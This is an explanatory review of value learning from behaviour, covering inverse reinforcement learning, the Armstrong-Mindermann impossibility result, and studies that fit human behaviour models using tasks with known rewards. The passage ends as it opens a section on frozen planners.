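# Learning to infer rewards from behaviour using examples with known rewards

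## Why behaviour alone does not reveal rewards, and what known rewards add

Reward inference is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The person's wants are represented by a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is for the person's goal. Most methods start from a fixed assumption about how people act on their wants, for instance that they choose well apart from random slips. A smaller family of methods learns from examples how people act on their wants. Each example pairs someone's recorded behaviour on a task with the reward function for that task, which the researchers already know. After training on many such pairs, the system must infer the reward function from new behaviour alone.

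One reason to infer a reward function from behaviour is that people often cannot write one down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an easy case (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and scrambling an egg as a hard one. Another reason is that imitation can at best match human performance, as the blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, whereas a system that knows the goal can look for better ways to reach it.

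### Rewards, policies and returns

Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a café on square 1 and a library on square 5. A person stands on square 3 and at each step can move left, move right or stay put.

The corridor is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of acting over time. An MDP has a set of states (here, the five squares), a set of actions (the three moves), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a starting state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every move in the corridor succeeds.

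Suppose the person wants to be in the library, so r is 1 for each step spent on square 5 and 0 for each step elsewhere. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "move right until square 5, then stay". The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way:

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, staying on square 5 forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from square 3, two moves away, going to square 5 and staying there gives a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return, given the reward function.

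Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of a demonstrator (the person or simulated agent being observed) and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Rawat and Rust credit Ng and Russell with introducing it in 2000, and show that econometricians had already been working on much the same problem under another name. It works at scale in some settings. The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

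To get from behaviour to reward one needs a behaviour model, also called a planner: the rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. On square 3, for someone who wants the library, Q is 8.1 for moving right, 7.29 for staying and 6.56 for moving left. With β = 1, the person moves right 60% of the time, stays 27% and moves left 13%. With β = 5, they move right 98% of the time.

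This calculation can also be reversed to infer what someone wants from how they move. Someone who wanted the café would have the mirror-image values and would move right only 13% of the time. A single step to the right therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the library rather than the café by between four and five. If people really are Boltzmann-rational, a few more steps leave little doubt about which one the person wants.

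People's mistakes are not, in general, random noise around good choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway because they underestimated the work. Random noise cannot represent a mistake that goes in the same direction every time, so a method that assumes such noise cannot tell that the student wanted to finish earlier rather than later. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) similarly criticises models of how people infer each other's mental states, because most of them place all error in the choice of action and leave out mistaken goals and plans. Boltzmann rationality is also an odd model of limited thinkers because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026)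 notes, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to follow the formula exactly.

A wrong behaviour model can cause serious errors in reward inference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, even with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. It also cites Hong and colleagues, who showed that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

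### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that, without further assumptions, we cannot stop assuming a behaviour model and instead infer both the model and the reward from behaviour. NeurIPS published their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, in 2018.

Let p be the planner, R the reward function and π the policy that the demonstrator follows. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The person in the corridor might love the café, hate it, or care only about square 2, and still walk to the library in each case.

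That planner is silly, but others are harder to dismiss. The negative of a planner p, written −p, treats every reward as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R). A person who wants the library and chooses well therefore behaves exactly like a person who hates the library and chooses as badly as possible. Both walk right and stay at the library.

An agent that guesses the wrong reward can do almost as badly as possible. Its regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return it actually gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. In the corridor, suppose a robot on square 3 acts on the person's behalf and knows only that the person's reward is either r or −r. Going to the library gives regret 0 under r and 8.1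 under −r, and staying away gives the reverse. Tossing a coin between the two gives an expected regret of 4.05 under either reward. The robot cannot guarantee less, because its regrets under r and −r always add up to 8.1.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Even with the right behaviour model in hand, expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. One can pick any bounded function Φ of the state and replace r(s, a) with

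r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along any path the extra terms cancel, apart from the one at the start, which no action can affect. An agent that optimises the altered reward in the same environment therefore does the right thing anyway. Confusing r with −r makes it do the opposite of the right thing.

### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what they would do in situations that never come up, so further observation cannot help. Moving the person to new environments does not help either, because the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) make the same predictions in all of them. Paul Christiano had posed the same problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He asked how to find a reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing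 power and a lookup table of everything the human would do after any sequence of observations, and he considered the problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person lets a system imitate them perfectly, but to do better than the person, the system also needs a model of which actions were mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue that it favours the wrong pairs. Some useless pairs have very short programs. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes and greedily maximises reward. In a third, the reward for that action is -1 and the person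 greedily minimises reward. A program for any pair that fits the data, including the true one, already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few extra lines turn that program into one for any of the useless pairs, so their shortest programs can't be much longer than that of the simplest pair that fits.

They argue that the true pair is longer because it has to encode human bias in detail. Their example is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, shift what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large the shift is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

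This half of the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture and call their support for it mostly qualitative. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, and their examples do not rule out that a complicated planner-reward pair could be the shortest way of producing it.

The argument about the sign-flipped pair needs no such conjecture. The programs for (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by only the few symbols needed for two minus signs, and switching to another programming language can easily change their lengths by more than that. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not distinguish them either, because flipping the signs adds almost no running time. So simplicity might conceivably rule out the useless pairs, but it gives no solid reason to prefer a person's reward to its negative.

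### How do people manage it?

People routinely infer each other's goals from behaviour. When they see a stranger walk into a library, they assume the stranger meant to go in, and don't consider that the stranger might be trying to avoid libraries and failing.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must bring something extra to the task. They call these extras normative assumptions, meaning shared beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post in the same series as *What is ambitious value learning?*, contains a similar guess, that people have built-in priors linking behaviour to preferences. In the comments, one reader proposed that people simulate each other on similar brains,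 and cited as evidence that they do this less well when the other person's mind works very differently. This is plausible, but nobody in the exchange tested it.

Two explanations of the same behaviour can lead to different outcomes when somebody else acts on the inferred reward. Suppose one business owner maximises profit and another "anti-optimises" negative profit. A capable assistant that believes the second description, and takes "wants negative profit" at face value, will try to lose the owner's money. Another reader did not expect to be able to tell the two owners apart and suspected that there was no relevant difference. That seems right for predicting what the owners will do next.

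In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how much an observer has to assume even in an ordinary case. Alice holds a full house and can call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and her call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in real life one would watch Alice in other situations, such as when she knows what Bob holds, but they add that interpreting those situations already requires many normative assumptions. Examining the internal workings of Alice's mind might help, if one could tell what they represent.

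### What known rewards add

Known rewards let the data supply one of these missing assumptions. Suppose the experimenter in the corridor example tells the person to reach the library and pays them for every step they spend there, so the reward is known to be r. The person walks right, as a planner that picks the best action would. A planner that picks the worst action would stay away from the library. This one labelled pair (behaviour on a task together with the known reward for that task) therefore rules out the sign-flipped planner. If the same person later walks left by their own choice, we can reasonably infer that they want the café.

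Labelled pairs can also expose less extreme quirks. Suppose they show that a demonstrator always stops one square short of the goal. If the demonstrator then walks right and stops on square 4, a method that assumes good choices infers that they like square 4, while a method trained on the labelled pairs infers that they want the library, one square further on. But the pairs cannot supply information that is missing from the behaviour. If someone stands still whatever their goal, no amount of training will reveal what they want on a given day.

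A known reward lets us choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, because the reward label comes from outside the behaviour. That label can be wrong. If a participant ignores the instructions and heads for the café, the model learns from behaviour paired with the wrong reward. The behaviour model also has to carry over from the tasks with known rewards to the tasks without them. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption because people probably have special habits for particular kinds of task.

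Even then, a person could maximise reward on every tested task and minimise it on all the others. A finite set of labelled pairs cannot exclude this, so every method in the family also assumes that the behaviour model follows a reasonably regular pattern. All learning from examples requires the same kind of assumption, and it is much easier to accept than having no evidence about whether a person is for or against the library.

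### Indirect and direct methods

One of the two ways to use labelled pairs is an indirect method, which learns the behaviour model first. This model, b, takes in a reward function and outputs behaviour. The method adjusts b until b(r) matches what the demonstrator did on each task with known reward r. It then holds b fixed and, given new behaviour, searches for the reward function that best explains it. Several of the projects that Schwarzer and colleagues review estimate only a single trait, such as the β in the Boltzmann formula or the person's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to stand in for the entire planner.

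A direct method trains a function f, without a behaviour model, to predict the reward at a state s from the behaviour and s, so that f(behaviour, s) ≈ r(s). Training usually minimises the average squared error over the labelled pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, and Schwarzer and colleagues named their version supervised reward inference. Given new behaviour, the trained function returns a reward without any search. The labelled states need not appear in the recorded behaviour. The behaviour shows which task the person had in mind, and the labels can cover any states that a robot trained on the inferred reward might later reach.

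The two routes can give different answers from the same data. Suppose square 4 has a printer, and the training set contains 100 walks, 90 by people who wanted the library and 10 by people who wanted the printer. All 10 printer-users stop on square 4, as do 30 of the library-goers, who get distracted. Then a new person stops on square 4.

Suppose an indirect method has learned that library-goers stop there a third of the time and printer-users always do. If it picks the reward that makes the behaviour most likely, it picks the printer. To account for how rare printer-users are, it separately needs the 9-to-1 ratio of library-goers to printer-users.

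A direct method already accounts for that ratio. Of the 40 people in training who stopped on square 4, 30 wanted the library, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is a reward of 0.75 for square 5 and 0.25 for square 4. This is the posterior mean reward, the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. An indirect method that multiplies by the 9-to-1 ratio also gives 75%.

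Both kinds of method need a collection of tasks with known rewards, which standard inverse reinforcement learning does not require. An indirect method can make up for scarce data with built-in knowledge about how people plan, if that knowledge is correct. A direct method has no such knowledge built in, so it must learn everything from the examples.

Neither should be confused with learning the reward for one task from annotated states, which also goes by the name of reward learning. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, did this for a simulated robot arm with four jobs, among them stacking a banana and putting an object into a box. In one version the labels marked, moment by moment, whether the arm had solved the task, for between 16 and 47 recorded episodes per job. A neural network learned to predict the labels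 from camera images, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training the arm. In another version they had no moment-by-moment labels and simply took a set of successful episodes as examples of the task done well. Either way the network learns what success looks like at banana-stacking. A fifth job would need new labels or new successful episodes of its own, because nothing in the training connects the way someone behaves to what they want. That connection is what labelled pairs from many tasks provide, and the reason why it matters so much whether people in deployment resemble the people in the training data. They can differ in four ways:

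- Goals: people want different things, or want the same things with different frequency.
- Behaviour model: people act differently on the same wants.
- Kinds of behaviour seen: people do things that nobody did in the training examples.
- Situations visited: an agent trained on the inferred reward reaches states that the reward labels never covered.

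## Estimating one trait of the demonstrator: mistaken beliefs and degree of rationality

An indirect method that fits only one trait of the demonstrator can work with a few dozen demonstrations because it has so little to learn. But it has to use that trait to explain everything unusual about the person, including unrelated habits. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2022, and its two main tests on people had 12 and 7 participants, so the results are preliminary.

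### Mistaken beliefs about how actions work

Someone who hits a tennis ball into the net usually wanted it to go over but misjudged what the swing would do. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people make this kind of mistake, acting almost optimally given wrong beliefs about how their actions affect the world.

Suppose the person in the corridor now drives a cart whose left and right buttons are wired backwards. A person who wants the library and doesn't know about the wiring presses right, and the cart rolls towards the café. An observer who assumes the person knows about the wiring will conclude that they want the café, while one who knows what the person believes about the buttons will correctly infer that they want the library.

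Ordinary supervised learning cannot recover this belief. It can model the real cart from records of the state, the action and the next state, but those records don't include the next state that the person expected. Since the goal is known, Reddy and colleagues instead look for beliefs about the buttons that would make the recorded presses a good way to reach the library.

Their algorithm is called inverse soft Q-learning. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the person gives to ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and let Rᵢ be the known reward function of training task i. The person's behaviour on task i then follows three equations:

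Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

Vᵢ(s) = log Σ_a exp(Qᵢ(s, a))

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(Qᵢ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Qᵢ(s, b))

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. The value of an action is the immediate reward the person expects plus the discounted value of the state they expect to reach. The second line defines the value of a state as a smoothed maximum of its action values. If three actions have values 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, V is 8.61, slightly above the largest. The third line is the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1.

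Each task has its own Qᵢ, because the goals differ. All tasks share the same T, because what the person believes about the buttons does not depend on where they are going. The algorithm searches for the Qᵢ and the T that make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

minimise −Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

The inner sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and δᵢ(s, a) is the soft Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The constraint is needed because T does not appear in the likelihood. Without the constraint, Qᵢ could be any table of numbers that reproduces the button presses, and we could infer nothing about beliefs from the presses.

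Since it is hard to enforce the constraint exactly, Reddy and colleagues turn it into a penalty and minimise

−Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ_{s,a} δᵢ(s, a)²

where ρ sets how much a violation costs. Gradient descent adjusts the Qᵢ and T together. If the states are continuous, nobody can add up the penalty over all of them, so the algorithm uses a random sample of states and actions. In that case T also predicts a single next state and not a spread of possibilities.

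One way to use the learned T on a new task is to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with T in place of the real dynamics, which yields a reward function. Another way needs no reward function. When the person presses a button, the system infers where they expected to go next and takes whatever real action leads there. With the badly wired cart, it would swap the buttons.

### Why one training task is not enough

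Suppose a cart is wired correctly and the only training task is to reach the library. The person starts on square 3, presses right twice and stops. They may believe that the right button moves the cart one square, or that it takes the cart straight to the library from anywhere. Either belief would explain the presses. Reddy and colleagues point out that this ambiguity arises whenever there is only one training task, because the learned T can predict that every action leads to the best possible next state for that task. Such a T explains the training data but is useless for any other goal.

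A second task, reaching the café, still leaves the person's beliefs uncertain, since they might think the left button carries the cart straight to the café. A third task, stopping on square 4, helps a lot. The person presses right once and stops. If they expected that button to take them to the library, they would have to be planning to overshoot and come back. Each further task rules out more of these strange beliefs, because the same T has to explain the person's behaviour in every task.

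Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting what the person could believe. Under their action intent prior, the person may be confused about which action does what, but every outcome they expect must be one that some real action could produce. For example, they may think that the left action moves them right, but not that an action makes them jump straight to the library.

They tested both ideas on a 7×7 grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target, with 1,000 demonstrations per training task. For one simulated user, they scrambled the four direction keys the same way everywhere. For another, the scrambling varied across the grid, so that "left" might lead down in the top half and right in the bottom half. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew, and the uniform scrambling was much easier to learn. The action intent prior helped with the uniform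 scrambling and had mixed effects with the varying kind.

In a second simulation, a user steered a point to a target in a continuous square. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user acted as though the keys controlled velocity and there was no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm recovered this belief, learning a model in which velocity did not carry over from one step to the next and the keys moved the point directly. With assistance based on this model, the user tended to go straight to the target.

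Only one experiment in the paper infers rewards, and it again uses the grid with uniformly scrambled keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the right rewards when it assumed the user knew the real dynamics, but found them when it used the learned beliefs instead. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that estimates beliefs and rewards at the same time, without any known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first on tasks with known rewards. They connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and add that their own algorithm could in principle run without known rewards but usually finds the wrong beliefs that way.

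Joint estimation can work if one assumes enough about the demonstrator. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes and misjudges the odds. It believes, for example, that food appears in the first box with probability 0.20 per step when the true figure is 0.15. From the animal's actions and the cues it saw, they recovered both its mistaken beliefs and the subjective penalties it assigned to travelling and opening a box. This is consistent with the impossibility result because Wu and colleagues assume that the animal plans rationally and knows the structure of the task, which leaves only a handful of numbers to find. Their simulated animal met these assumptions by design. The same is true of Reddy and colleagues' simulated users, so these simulations do not show whether people resemble the simulated demonstrators.

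### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers described the game's physics by seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. They drew 100 random settings of these numbers, and the algorithm identified which settings best explained the unassisted play, using five demonstrations per landing site.

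Participants flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When the system translated their key presses from the slow game they seemed to have in mind to the real one, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and agreement with "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.92 to 4.00. Participants also switched between actions faster with help, at 84 actions per minute compared with 18 without it.

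This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the algorithm correctly inferred people's beliefs. Nobody knows what the participants believed about the physics, so the learned model could not be checked against their actual beliefs. A player who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts late would make similar errors, and an algorithm that can adjust only the player's assumed physics has to attribute those errors to mistaken beliefs. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help most beginners whatever they believe.

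The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. The researchers assisted each participant using a model trained on the pooled data of all earlier participants. When they later trained a model on that participant's own play, it came out the same, so the model seems to capture something that beginners at this game have in common. Because the assistance required only an estimate of where the player wanted to go next, the study did not test whether the learned beliefs would help to infer a real person's reward function.

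### People who learn with practice

The algorithm assumes that T stays fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for somebody who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. Their data partly support this. When playing without help, participants tended to disagree that they had improved over time (3.08 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral), though with help the figure was 5.83. People may not learn much about the game's physics in 45 rounds. But these ratings are self-reported, and the researchers varied the order of the two conditions because people might get better at the game.

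People do learn over longer periods. In *Skill-based human-robot cooperation in tele-operated path tracking*, Enayati, Ferrigno and de Momi (2018) studied operators who steer a robot along a path remotely. They had seven novices train once a day for a week to trace the learning curve, then chose the performance measures that showed the learning best.

Correcting for a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs can make reward inference badly wrong once the demonstrator learns the truth. Suppose the person with the badly wired cart notices the problem and starts pressing left to go to the library. A system that still assumes the old beliefs will infer that they want the café. An observer who had assumed all along that the person understood the cart would now infer the right destination.

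If an assistant swaps the cart's buttons to match the driver's mistaken belief, the cart goes wherever the driver expects, so the driver never sees evidence of the mistake. The belief may then stay fixed, as the method requires, but only because of the assistance, and the driver would still press the wrong buttons on the same cart without it.

An alternative is to keep updating the estimate of the person as they change. Enayati and colleagues trained classifiers to judge an operator's skill from how they followed a path, and adjusted the robot's help accordingly to avoid needlessly restricting skilled operators. In a second experiment, novices and experts followed several different paths with help matched to their estimated skill. The results supported the skill estimates, but Enayati and colleagues say only that the results "hint at feasibility" for the customised help. Everyone knew the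 path in advance, which made it possible to judge their skill. Schwarzer and colleagues count this work and a 2019 paper by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues among the methods that fit part of a behaviour model on known rewards. They also mention Milliken and Hollinger, who in 2017 estimated people's driving expertise using the knowledge that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. A robot can use a skill score to decide how much help to give, but inferring a reward also requires a formula that connects skill to behaviour.

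### How reliably people choose

The Boltzmann formula provides such a connection through β, its measure of reliability. Researchers often leave β at 1 or choose some other convenient value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured it, and did so separately for each way in which a person can show a robot what they want. In a demonstration, the person does the task themselves. In a comparison, they look at two trajectories and pick the better one. In an emergency stop, they choose the moment at which the robot should halt. For a comparison between trajectories A and B with total rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula becomes

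P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

Steering a robot with awkward controls is harder than saying which of two runs was better. A model of the same person may therefore need a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons.

In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a known reward function, collect feedback, and choose the β under which that feedback is most likely. They then hold β fixed and use new feedback to infer an unknown reward.

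Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on a 10×10 grid with tiles in four colours, where a reward function gives each colour a value. They fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown one. They computed the posterior mean reward, found the best policy for it, and measured that policy's regret on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as moving at random. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default β of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

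Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the corridor, suppose a person who wants the library slips and steps left from square 3. With β = 1, this step favours the café over the library by less than 5 to 1, and a few steps to the right will correct the error. With β = 5, the same slip favours the café by about 2,200 to 1. If the person really slips as often as β = 1 implies, an observer who assumes β = 5 will soon be almost certain of something false. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after any suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When the assumed β is too low, the observer stays unsure for longer and hedges. They conclude that it is better to assume a lower β when in doubt.

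They also offer a proof that the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β if the person never makes mistakes. This is not correct in general. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward function. A reward function under which the person's choice is better than the alternatives by a wider margin has a higher likelihood than the true one. The simulations do not depend on this proof, and they show that assuming a low β adds little regret. However, it made the inferred values of the colours less accurate, even where the resulting policy was about as good.

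Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. No value of β describes these people exactly, but a fitted β still helped with the first two biases. When a simulated person had both, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, each with a margin of about 0.1. Fitting β did not help with optimism. One likely reason is that the best-fitting β for an optimist changed from one reward function to the next, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks did not carry over.

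The user study had seven participants. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. For demonstrations, participants used the arrow keys to move a circle at six steps per second, and it kept sliding if they didn't press a key. For comparisons, they had no time limit and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. Each participant gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of these and tested reward inference on the fifth, repeating this with each of the five held out in turn.

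Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A system that assumes β = 1 for every kind of feedback doesn't account for participants' comparisons being far more informative than their demonstrations, so it requests the wrong kind. In the simulations, the best kind of feedback depended on β even when β was the same for every kind. Demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, and comparisons were more informative when they were unreliable, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the many options that reveal nothing.

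These p-values warrant some caution because the 35 trials came from only seven people. Ghosal and colleagues also deliberately made demonstrations hard and comparisons easy, a setting where separate values of β should help most. They acknowledge that calibration assumes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. This is easy when the reward is points for coloured tiles, but would be much harder for a preference such as how tidy to keep a kitchen.

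Later work has focused more on the range of feedback than on the calibration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of what is good or bad. Like Ghosal and colleagues, it treats each type as a choice the person makes from a set of options.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

An observer who assumes a low β gives less weight to what a person does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality* that mistakes can also be informative, sometimes more so than perfect behaviour.

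Their simplest example has two options, one worth nothing and one worth a positive amount θ. A perfect chooser always takes the second option, so an observer can't tell from their choices how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so an observer who knows β and watches for long enough can work out θ. Knowing θ matters once circumstances change, for instance if the better option gains a drawback and a robot has to decide whether it is still worth having.

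Systematic biases can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to move into a lane with two other cars in it, using four possible reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between the two cars under all four reward functions. When it planned only three or five steps ahead, it still merged if speed mattered little, but swung off the road to overtake if speed mattered a lot. Chan and colleagues then calculated the log loss for an observer who knew the driver's planning horizon, where a lower loss means the observer gives more probability to the true reward function. The loss was 1.386 before the observer saw any driving and 1.383 after it watched the driver with a horizon of seven steps, so it had learned almost nothing. The loss fell to 0.824 with a horizon of five steps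 and to 0.690 with three.

They found the same pattern in 20 small, randomly generated environments, where they compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect rationality. Given enough behaviour to watch, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality for at least one strength of the bias. That is a generous standard, and many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Biases can help, but how often they do so in real people is unknown.

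The observer has to know about the bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues, who got useful results by fitting the Boltzmann formula to biased people. Part of the explanation may be that 10 is a high value, so some of the errors in Chan and colleagues' experiment came from overconfidence rather than from the wrong kind of formula. Ghosal and colleagues found that for short-sighted demonstrators, raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 made inference worse and lowering it to 0.5 made it better.

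Chan and colleagues worked only with simulations, partly because labelling a real person's behaviour with their reward function requires an experimenter to find out what that function is. If the experimenter relies on a theory of how wants show up in behaviour or in what people say, and the theory is wrong, the labels will be wrong too, and nobody will be able to tell from the data. The Lunar Lander and coloured-grid studies avoid this problem by telling participants what to aim for. But they therefore measure how people pursue goals set by someone else, and people may plan differently for their own goals.

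More encouragingly, Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength often still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. But researchers must still specify the kind of bias in advance. Shah and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by learning the demonstrator's whole planner from data.

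## Learning the demonstrator's whole planning process

An observer who guesses which bias a person has can guess wrong. For instance, the observer might attribute the graduate student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight near-term rewards, and infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. As Shah and colleagues point out, nobody would want an assistant to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. To avoid such guesses, Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn how the demonstrator plans.

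They write the planner as a function D that takes a world model w and a reward function r and returns a policy π, so D(w, r) = π. The world model contains the states, the actions, the transition rule and the number of steps to plan for. The world model is always accurate, so any bias must be in D. In principle, this includes false beliefs. For example, if a driver doesn't know that the cart's buttons are wired backwards, the driver's D receives the true wiring but plans as if the buttons were wired normally.

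### A neural network with planning built in

The network imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy when the reward function is known. Value iteration gives every state a value, starting at 0, and updates all the values in rounds:

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ r(s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Suppose someone in the corridor wants the library, with γ = 0.9 as before. After one round, square 5 has a value of 1 and the other squares have 0. After two rounds, square 4 has 0.9 and square 5 has 1.9. After three, the values from left to right are 0, 0, 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71. Each round carries the library's value one square further, so it takes five rounds to reach square 1. The values eventually settle at 10 for square 5 and 8.1 for square 3. The best move from any square then leads to the neighbour with the highest value.

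In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed that a convolutional network, the kind used to recognise images, can carry out these rounds. A convolutional layer slides a small window across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Here the image is a map of the grid with a reward and a current value on each square, and each action has its own window. The window for "move right" puts most of its weight on the square to the right. If moves sometimes slip sideways, it also puts a little weight on the squares above and below. The network then keeps the largest result for each square, which is the "max" in the formula, and feeds the new values back into the same layer for the next round.

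Training can set the weights in the windows to values other than the true transition probabilities, so the network can represent some biases naturally. For example, if a person underestimates the risk of slipping, the windows would put too little weight on the squares to the side.

The number of rounds limits how far ahead the network can plan. Tamar and colleagues set it in proportion to the grid's size, so that value could spread from the goal to every square. Shah and colleagues used 10 rounds on 14×14 grids, where getting between opposite corners takes 26 moves even without walls. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that the network could express exact value iteration only with a long enough horizon, and that he thought his was too short. He also said that the network was learning so poorly that he tried to work out by hand which weights would produce optimal plans. He found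 that no such weights existed in his design, and learning improved a lot once he added another layer to process the rewards.

### Finding rewards with a frozen planner

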